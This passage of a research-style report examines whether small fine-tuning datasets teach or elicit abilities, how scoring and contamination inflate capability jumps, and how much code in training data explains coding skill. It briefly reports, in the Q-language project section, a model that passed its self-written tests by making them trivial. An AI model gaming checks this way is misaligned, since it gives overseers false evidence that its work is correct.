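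Putting the same kind of knowledge into a model's parameters usually takes more text. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes learning from small specialist collections as very inefficient, and proposes generating many varied texts from the originals and training on those. This fits the results for Gleam and MoonBit, where training on whole files and documentation helped far more on hard problems than training on the smaller sets of functions.

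An earlier attempt to copy ChatGPT failed because the models picked up its confident style much more easily than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models made little or no progress towards ChatGPT's performance, except on tasks that the imitation data covered closely. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

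### Which gains are which?

The earlier cases can be sorted, though some only tentatively:

| Case | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat style in LIMA | Elicitation | A good prompt does much of the same work |
| About 1,000 mathematics solutions | Mostly elicitation | The gains depend heavily on the starting model |
| Reinforcement learning on one problem | Mostly elicitation | Random rewards gave a related model large gains |
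| Codex, 100 billion tokens of Python | Teaching | The original model solved no HumanEval problems and the dataset was huge |
| Gleam and MoonBit | Teaching | Pretraining had included almost no code in either language |
| Q, 542 problems | Both | The model could already read some Q and write Python, but had to learn to write Q |
| 78 agent trajectories | Unclear | Most of the gain was on similar tasks with the same tools |
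| phi-1's exercises | Unclear | They improved work with libraries they didn't cover, but were numerous enough to teach a lot |
| Codex-S | Unclear | Its results with one and with 100 attempts allow either reading |

The mathematics solutions may also have taught the Qwen model something new. They came largely from stronger models and contained long chains of checking and correction, which the Qwen model might rarely have produced by itself. But the older Qwen model failed with the same examples, so the solutions weren't enough without the right earlier training.

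The 78 agent trajectories could have taught the model the conventions of one command-line program while bringing out planning skills it already had. Training on the same tasks recorded with different tools would help separate these effects. Phi-1's better use of libraries that don't appear in the exercises must have drawn on pretraining, but some of its improvement on short Python functions could come from a new ability.

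Codex-S is harder to judge. Its training set kept only problems that Codex had solved at least once in 100 attempts, which suggests elicitation. Yet it gained more than twice as much with 100 attempts per problem as with one, whereas Yue and colleagues found that the advantage of training shrank as attempts increased. This doesn't prove that Codex-S learned to solve new kinds of problem, because if training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.2% to 1%, pass@1 rises by less than one point but pass@100 rises from 18% to 63%. Giving the original Codex thousands of attempts at the problems that only Codex-S solved would show whether it could solve them too.

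## When is a jump produced by the way ability is measured?

Most tests of programming and mathematics give no credit for a nearly correct answer, and this alone can make steady improvement look like a jump. A score can also rise because the training data resembles the test, or by chance. Much of the evidence for capability jumps comes from a few well-known tests, some with only 30 problems, so each of these explanations needs checking.

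### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a program has 20 steps, and it works only if every step is right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole program works with probability p^20:

| Reliability per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the program works |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |
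| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. Raising accuracy per step from 70% to 80% removes two wrong steps on average but hardly changes the success rate on the whole task. An increase from 90% to 97% removes fewer wrong steps but raises the success rate by 42 percentage points.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this argument to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The researchers tested it on multiplication and addition with GPT-3 and related models. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them right, performance improved smoothly.

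Small tests make jumps in ability look larger. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 has an 85% chance of solving none in a 164-problem test such as HumanEval, so it will probably appear unable to program. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, which were exact match with the right answer and choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question. The team also created the effect on purpose in small image networks. These networks got steadily better at reproducing pictures, but they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the team counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

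Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning. If a dataset raises reliability from 90% to 97% per step, a 20-step program works about four and a half times as often. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors aren't, but Codex showed a similar pattern. Its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each extra operation.

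Users need the whole program to work, and one wrong step in 20 can make it useless, so going from 12% to 54% is still a large gain for them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make this point about practical and policy decisions, where the outcome that matters may be all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want. Their argument doesn't dispute the gain, but it weakens the inference that something abrupt happened inside the model.

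*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the choice of measure also depends on what counts as mastering a task. A graded score gives partial credit for a sum with one wrong digit, but a model that keeps getting a digit wrong arguably can't add.

Some jumps remain even with graded scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability models gave to the right option on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, also began to rise only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary.

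There are also objections to how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps. Part of their analysis used an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although the last step, from 20% to 90%, looks like a jump.

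### Training on the test task

A model can also do better on a test because it was trained more on that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, since the test's own questions need not appear in the training data. For instance, developers may add questions and answers to the pretraining text, or choose that text by its effect on test scores.

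The team compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and on the same set of 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

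To check this explanation, they recreated the gap by fine-tuning some of the older models on the task data. These models then scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Training all of the models on that data removed the advantage.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, usually score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The reverse change to MMLU cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models' advantage was therefore mostly in handling the multiple-choice format, and they may not have known much more.

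Practice also lowered the amount of pretraining compute at which the ability seemed to appear. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at around 1.3 × 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly 23 times fewer. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute also fit better after fine-tuning, explaining 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%.

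For multiple-choice tests, this is good evidence that a large gain can come from learning the format. The mathematics result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 problems, or about 200 million tokens, are enough to teach a model a lot. Equal scores after equal preparation also don't show that the newer models' original advantage was worthless, because a model that can already solve school mathematics problems is more useful than one that first needs this training.

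### Predicting a jump before it happens

Snell and colleagues use the same effect to predict when larger models will become able to do a task that current models fail. They worked with saved versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their formula keeps a model's score flat until its pretraining loss L falls below a point E, and then lets the score rise in a straight line:

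score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is roughly the score from guessing, and A sets how fast the score improves. Fine-tuning on a task raises E, so models with a higher loss, which are weaker, begin to succeed. The more examples D they used, the further E moved, following

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted values. To predict when a model will succeed without fine-tuning, the team extended this curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

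They fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter versions, which scored close to chance, and checked it against the larger models. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. For MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict the change from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but they needed about half for the other two tests, which cover common sense and grammar. The GSM8K result is a little less clean because three of the small models had technically already passed the point of change, though they scored below 3%, and one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

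The team also tried a harder case, the APPS programming problems, of which the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. Using the law, they predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no Llama 2 model that large to test the prediction.

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* (2025) extends the method to SWE-bench. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B on varying amounts of data, which raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%. Their fitted law had a root-mean-square error of 2.22 for Llama and 1.02 for Qwen, and explained 95% and 99% of the variation. The curve therefore describes the two fine-tuned models well, but predicting the performance of a larger model left out of the fit would be a much stronger test.

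If the law holds, a jump after fine-tuning can preview what a somewhat larger model would do with only a prompt. Snell and colleagues don't know why this happens. Fine-tuning might bring out an ability the smaller model already has, or speed up a change that further pretraining would also have produced.

### How much did phi-1's exercises resemble the test?

Phi-1's score on HumanEval rose from 29% to 50.6% after fine-tuning on short Python exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for HumanEval problems that shared a run of 13 words with an exercise. They found four, but all were false positives.

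This kind of check misses pairs of problems that differ only in wording. One HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list, and one of the exercises is to find the two closest holes on a line. Their solutions are the same apart from the names. To find such pairs, the team compared numerical summaries of the code and then its syntax trees, which describe a program's structure without its variable names.

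At the strictest threshold, which required a 95% match between syntax trees, 71 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises. The team removed the matching exercises, retrained phi-1 and compared both versions with StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters:

| HumanEval problems | Number | Phi-1 | Phi-1 retrained without close matches | StarCoder with a helpful prompt |
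|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to an exercise | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Not similar | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

This removed about 5% of the exercises and left the total score unchanged. Looser thresholds removed up to 40% of them, and the retrained models scored between 45.1% and 46.3%. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, does not explain phi-1's performance.

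Copying solutions from near-identical exercises, the simplest form of contamination, can't explain most of the gain. A model retrained without the close matches still scored at least 16 points above the base model, so about three-quarters of the gain remained even after the heaviest pruning.

Phi-1's lead over StarCoder came entirely from problems similar to the exercises phi-1 had trained on. It solved 17 more of those than StarCoder did and two fewer of the rest. Phi-1 solved 81.7% of the similar problems and 26.9% of the others, a gap of 55 points. Difficulty explains part of that gap, since the similar problems were also easier for StarCoder, which had not trained on the exercises. But StarCoder's gap was only 29 points.

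The base model's score on each group is missing. If its correct answers were split in the same proportion as StarCoder's, it solved about 29 of the similar problems and 19 of the others. Fine-tuning would then have added 29 correct answers on the similar problems and only six on the others. This is a rough guess, but it shows how a large total gain could include only a small gain on unfamiliar problems.

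The 50 new problems provide better evidence of a real improvement, from 37% to 52%, because the people who wrote them had not seen the exercises. However, StarCoder scored 51% on them, so phi-1 led it by only one point, compared with 17 points on HumanEval when StarCoder had no helpful prompt. The paper calls phi-1's score on the new problems "significantly higher" than StarCoder's, which is hard to justify for one point on 50 problems. It also states that the models rank in the same order on the new problems as on HumanEval, but the 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 beat StarCoder without the helpful prompt on HumanEval (45% to 34%) and lost to it on the new problems (45% to 51%).

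The exercises made phi-1 better at writing short functions, but its HumanEval score overstates how well it compares with models that had less practice on such problems.

### Had Qwen seen the mathematics tests?

Many of the largest gains in mathematics come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether these models had memorised the problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and let it continue:

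| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, newer problems (LiveMathBench) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, newer problems (LiveMathBench) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The Qwen model's pretraining data very probably contained many of the older problems. A model can sometimes guess how a problem ends, but guessing can't plausibly explain an exact-match rate of 54.6% that drops to zero on newer problems. The Qwen model also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly and none from 2025.

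This may explain why even random rewards raised Qwen's MATH500 score. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, and trained the same Qwen model on them. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

They conclude that contamination caused the earlier gains from random rewards. But their new problems differ from competition mathematics in other ways, so the experiment doesn't rule out that random rewards helped by strengthening Qwen's habit of reasoning in code.

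The prompt format also made some gains look larger than they were. Qwen's base models scored much lower when Wu and colleagues used the official chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template.

### How large a gain could be chance?

One problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that controls the random choice of tokens. Scores on the small tests typically varied by 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also found large differences between runs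 on AIME 2025, and warns that even two sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions.

The team then re-evaluated published models with the same software, running the smallest tests ten times. Several models made by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed no significant improvement over it, including one series whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. DeepScaleR was an exception, improving from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

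Reinforcement learning on Qwen's mathematics models produced significant gains, but these often did not carry over to newer AIME problems. With LIMR, for example, the score rose from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 problems but fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on the 2025 problems. This would be expected if the model had seen some of the older problems, though the developers may also have tuned their methods to the older test.

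Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 problems, with solutions from DeepSeek R1, improved from 12.3% to 19.0% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 21.0% on AIME 2025. The gain on the newer problems is much larger than the variation between runs, which is good evidence that the small dataset helped.

The 32-billion-parameter model from the same project went from 8 to 15 correct answers on AIME 2024, a gain of 23 percentage points. It also gained 9 percentage points on the 500 problems of MATH500. If we treat each set of problems as a random sample, the AIME gain is only about 1.9 standard errors, while the MATH500 gain is about 4.5, so the smaller gain is much stronger statistical evidence of improvement.

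A gain can look too large if the starting score is measured too low. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem, starting from a score of 36.0% on MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the settings for each model and measured 51.7% for the same model before training. With that starting score, the gain would be about 22 points instead of 38.

### Checks for a reported jump

A claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of metric, prompt and subset of the data, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). For a gain from a small fine-tuning dataset, the evidence above suggests these checks:

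- Report a graded score alongside the pass rate, on a test large enough to detect rare successes.
- Give the comparison model the same practice with the task's format, and use the prompt and settings that suit each model best.
- Test on problems written after the model's training data was collected, and on tasks in a different format.
- Search for training examples that need the same solution as well as those that share its wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact text, near-duplicates and meaning. Outsiders usually can't do this for pretraining data, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on overlap with tests.
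- Run small tests at least ten times and report the spread. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) also recommends reporting pass@k, since an average can hide a loss of variety in the model's answers.
- Repeat the training on a model from another family, because some gains have appeared only with Qwen.

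## Are models good at code because their training data is full of it?

Code makes up less than a tenth of the first and largest stage of training in two recent general-purpose models, Olmo 3 and A.X K2. Models that train on more code usually program better, but the amount of code may not be the only reason models are good at it. Computers can also check programs automatically, developers put more work into code, and code may be easier to learn than other text. Rare programming languages help separate these explanations, because computers can check programs written in them just as easily but there is little of that code to train on.

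### How much of the training data is code?

The code share of a training corpus is the fraction of its tokens that is program code.

| Training data | Code share |
|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | 8% |
| Olmo 3, pretraining (2025) | 6.9% |
| Olmo 3, second stage (2025) | 20%, half of it Python rewritten by a language model |
| A.X K2, first stage (2026) | 8.6% |
| A.X K2, second stage (2026) | 18.8% |
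| A.X K2, later stages (2026) | 7.7% to 9.1% |
| Laguna XS.2, pretraining (2026) | 30.6%, plus 25.4% synthetic data and text mixed with code |
| Codex, GitHub training (2021) | 100% |

GitHub code makes up 8% of The Pile, according to Chen and colleagues. The figures for the A.X K2 model come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Laguna XS.2, a specialised coding model with 33 billion parameters, was pretrained on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Over 9 trillion of those tokens were raw code, more than 20 times as much as Olmo 3 processed in pretraining.

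The share of code in training data depends on how developers count it. For the second stage of A.X K2, the report gives 18.8% when the data is sorted by category but 7.4% when it is sorted by language, probably because the category also includes explanations of code in ordinary language. Published shares also tend to leave out code on ordinary web pages, such as the stray Python that Hernandez and colleagues had to allow for.

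For most models, the share of code in the pretraining data isn't public. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 releases of open models, and only three came with an adequate breakdown of the pretraining data by subject. None of those three was among the 27 that released the model's parameters without its full training data and code.

### Over-represented compared with what?

Code makes up a larger share of training data than of the text that developers can collect. Ettinger and colleagues gathered 9.31 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, of which 137 billion, or 1.5%, were code from GitHub. They raised code's share to 6.9% in the training mix.

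This was deliberate. The team trained many models of only 30 million parameters on different mixtures, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests that included programming. They also avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. Because they had 137 billion tokens of code, code could make up at most 9% to 16% of a mix this size, depending on the number of repeats. So a high share of code is partly due to developers wanting models that can program.

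Code probably makes up a larger share of training data than of all human writing, although nobody has a good count. Most emails, messages and office documents are private, whereas many programmers publish their code. Code is more clearly over-represented relative to the work people do, since programmers are very roughly 1% of the world's workers and many other jobs produce almost no text.

But several other subjects have more text than code does. *Olmix* (2026) breaks down a large collection of filtered web pages by topic and finds 393 billion tokens on health, 310 billion on finance and business, and 170 billion on crime and law. It lists only 18 billion tokens of Python in Stack-Edu, the code collection that Olmo 3 used. If quantity alone determined what models are good at, they should be better at medicine than at Python, though the two are hard to compare because medical advice has no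 equivalent of a program's tests.

### What more code does for a model

The simplest evidence comes from two open models trained on The Pile. Chen and colleagues compared them with GPT models of similar size, which had no deliberate training on code:

| Model | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 27.7% |
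| GPT models of similar size | near 0% | near 0% |

The GPT models almost never produced a working program even with 100 attempts, so they were more than just unreliable. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the rest of The Pile also differs from the GPT models' training text.

More concentrated training on code had a larger effect. An 85-million-parameter Codex model roughly matched GPT-Neo, which is about 30 times larger, and a 300-million-parameter Codex model roughly matched GPT-J, which is 20 times larger.

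Ettinger and colleagues ran more controlled trials. To test a dataset, they usually continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of it, mixed with an equal amount of web text. CraneCode, a set of Python files that a language model had rewritten to improve their style and content, raised the HumanEval score by 5.0 points, and by 13.5 points when they used 12.5 billion tokens of it. SwallowCode, the dataset that CraneCode imitates, raised the score by 10.3 points, about twice the gain from the smaller CraneCode trial. Both the amount of code and the way it was written therefore mattered.

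Training on more code doesn't always improve coding test scores. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) compared different mixtures of programming exercises and a curated collection of other data. The share of HumanEval problems solved within 20 attempts rose from 15.9% with no exercises to 22.6% when exercises made up 75% of the mixture. With exercises alone, it fell to 19.5%, a drop of about five problems.

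To find the best mixture, Poolside also trained about 60 small models on different combinations of more than 50 groups of data. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the mixture found this way improved the score on an extended version of HumanEval by 43% in relative terms over a mixture chosen by hand. Scores on school mathematics improved by 41%, so the benefit wasn't specific to code. Compared with the mixture for an earlier Poolside model, the final one for Laguna XS.2 gave more weight to web pages, mathematics, and synthetic data and text mixed with code.

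### Rare programming languages

To code well in several widely used languages, a model seems to need enough data in each, but not equal amounts. Stack-Edu has 31.3 billion tokens of Java, 18.0 billion of Python and 1.4 billion of Rust. Yet *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites tests in which leading models remained highly accurate in Rust and other less common mainstream languages.

Accuracy falls much further when there is almost no training data for a programming language. The model that solved 90% of HumanEval problems in Python solved only 6.5% in Gleam before further training. In Q, the best general model in the 2025 study solved fewer than 30% of the test problems.

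Sharma and Chopra studied a more extreme case, five esoteric languages that hardly anyone uses for practical work. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. Each of the 80 problems was a short standard task, such as adding two numbers or checking that brackets match. The researchers gave five leading models the language's documentation and tried several kinds of prompt, some with up to five rounds of corrections.

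Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, later gave six models the same problems in four of the languages. This time the models worked as agents that could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem.

| Language | GitHub repositories with the language's tag | Best score with prompting | Best score as an agent |
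|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not tested |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% | not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The prompting results show that skill in Python doesn't automatically carry over to a language with little data. Lack of data may not be the main cause, though, because these languages are also difficult by design. Models did best in Befunge-98, even though it has about 1/24 as many repositories as Brainfuck and fewer than Whitespace, which no model could write.

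Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open questions in mathematics. But a system that is good at mathematics may still find it hard to keep track of hundreds of Brainfuck symbols. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a causal test would require varying the amount of training data in an artificial language of matched complexity.

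As an agent, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across these languages, compared with at most 11.2% in any one of them with prompting. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% as an agent. Newer models have since come out, but they can improve on GPT-5.4's average by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The two strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language themselves. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

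A lot of training data in one language can therefore make up for a lack of it in another. This can also happen without tools when two languages look alike. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study in which a few examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. In the five languages they tested themselves, which work very differently from Python, three examples raised the average by only 0.8 points.

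### Can automatic checks explain it?

Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can run a program and score the result. Poolside turns changes that programmers made to public projects into training tasks. It keeps a task only if the original change passes the project's tests and an empty answer fails them, which left between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks out of about 236,000 changes. The final training stage for its Laguna models uses only rewards that a computer can verify.

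Automatic checks can't explain how models first learned to program, because GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Codex learned by predicting text, without any reward for working programs. Every rare language above also has an interpreter, a program that runs its code, so if checks were enough, models should learn these languages as easily as Python.

The Q project came close to testing this directly. According to its *Technical Report*, the team had a 32-billion-parameter model translate Python solutions into Q, with up to eight attempts per problem. A Q interpreter ran the attempts, and the successful translations became training data for the next round. In an early version, the model wrote the tests together with the solutions and often passed by making the tests trivial. Separating the two tasks and requiring several tests made the results more trustworthy, but fewer attempts succeeded.

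After several rounds, the process stalled because the model rarely solved the remaining problems, though the interpreter could still identify a correct program. The team then trained the model on a large collection of ordinary Q code, and the number of newly solved problems per round jumped before levelling off again. Raw code helped here when the interpreter's checks alone were no longer enough, but it doesn't help at every stage, since similar training had lowered the final score of the 7-billion-parameter model.

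Checks also help while a model is working, but only if the model is already capable. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Opus 4.6 scored higher when it was allowed more interpreter runs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to zero. Even with unlimited runs, Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, averaged only 11.3% across the four languages.

### Is code easier to learn than other text?

Code follows strict rules, and its comments and names often describe what it is meant to do. A file with a description followed by a working function resembles a question with its answer, which is also the format of HumanEval.

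Strict rules alone don't make a language easy for models to write. Brainfuck is far simpler than Python and just as strict, yet models wrote it badly. It lacks readable names. A Python program that generates Brainfuck can name a memory cell and reuse the same function for arithmetic, while a model writing Brainfuck directly has to track what each position means.

The generator's language made little difference. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the Brainfuck problems with generators written in Python, 77 in JavaScript and 79 in Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 64, 63 and 55. Stack-Edu contains about a thirteenth as much Rust as Python. The proportions in these models' training data are unknown, but the result suggests that a language's support for naming and reusing parts of a program matters more than having the most training data.

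This evidence is indirect because it concerns how models use a language, not how they learn one. A better test would be to train one model on a set of programs and another on the same programs with the comments and meaningful names removed, then compare how well the two models program.

### Do developers just work harder on code?

Developers put a lot of effort into making models good at programming. About 85% of the tokens in the supervised fine-tuning of Laguna XS.2 are records of agents writing software. This effort also affects which data developers choose. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, gave Python more weight and Java less after finding in trials that this helped on most of their coding tests. Developers who train a model on a high share of code have therefore often worked hard on its coding in other ways too.

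Leading models have different strengths, which would be consistent with their developers having different priorities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares them on an index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record, but 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Without knowing how much code and mathematics each company used, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the data, later training or something else.

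Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.6 score similarly on SWE-bench Verified (76.8% and 79.6%) but very differently when tested as agents in esoteric languages such as Brainfuck (11.3% and 86.9%). Developers have strong reasons to improve performance on tasks like those in SWE-bench and almost none to improve it in esoteric languages, so the similar SWE-bench scores may partly reflect effort aimed at that kind of task. However, the two strongest agents' high scores in the esoteric languages show that a model can do well in a language its developers had little reason to work on.

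### Chess as a comparison

Chess also has plenty of written records and exact rules, and a computer can easily tell who won. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points.

Even a small model can learn to play chess from game records alone. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a model with 50 million parameters only on the written moves of millions of games. The model won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated about 1300. It wasn't replaying memorised games, since by the tenth turn none of 100 sampled games still matched a game in the training data.

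Much larger general models have had mixed results:

| Model | Approximate rating | Known chess training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1750 | Not published |
| o3, low reasoning setting | 758 | Not published |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1874 | Not published |
| A Llama model trained on chess | 2630 | Specialised chess training |

The first and last ratings come from *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), and the rating for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, comes from *LLM CHESS* (2025). The rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from a leaderboard that The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported in April. These tests used different methods, so only large differences between the ratings are meaningful.

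OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. The paper doesn't give the number of games or their share of the training text.

Training on chess clearly matters, since the specialised Llama model plays at grandmaster level. The kind of games in the training data matters too. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes a small model trained only on games in which a strong chess program played White. The model played at a rating of about 2000 as White and lost every game as Black.

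o3's low chess rating shows that general reasoning ability and an easily checked game aren't enough to make a model a strong player. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a significant improvement in more recent models, from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, and describes the newer ones reasoning about familiar ideas such as king safety. More game records, better reasoning or direct training on chess could each explain the improvement.

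### How much does the code share explain?

Training on code explains much of why models can program at all. Models trained on almost no code failed even with 100 attempts per problem, and the Q model stopped improving until it was trained on more Q. But the share of code in the training data poorly predicts how well a model will program. Olmo 3 programs far better than GPT-J, although its pretraining data had a slightly smaller share of code. Olmo 3 is also larger and was trained on much more text, including a second stage with 20% code.

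The share of code in the training data explains even less about the effect of a small fine-tuning dataset. Phi-1 had already trained almost entirely on Python and Python textbooks before fine-tuning on Python exercises raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%. The exercises were more Python, so the improvement must have come from their content and how closely they matched the task. The exercises could build on knowledge from pretraining, but with that knowledge alone the model scored only 29%.

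The effect also appears in mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues generated 1.14 billion tokens of new math problems and solutions, modelled on a public training set, and mixed them with an equal amount of web text. Training on this mixture raised scores on two math tests by 13.2 and 13.9 points, although mathematical web pages made up only 2.6% of the original pretraining data. The team kept questions with answers out of the first stage of pretraining partly because such data tends to affect test scores disproportionately.

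Some large gains require no training. Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents a small library of Python functions for generating Brainfuck, which contained no solutions to the test problems. With the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 of the 80 problems, up from 12, while a written description of the same strategy left it at 12. Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the library.

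## Does training on code improve abilities other than coding?

Training on code can make a language model better at some kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic with long numbers or turning sentences into formal notation. It can also make the model worse at recalling facts and at some tasks about language itself. Most of the effects in controlled experiments are modest. Those experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how much code contributes to the abilities of the largest models.

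### A conjecture about GPT-3.5

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. The original GPT-3 was poor at this, but some of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models of 2022 were good at it. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) suggested in a widely cited post, *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, that the skill was probably a side effect of training on code.

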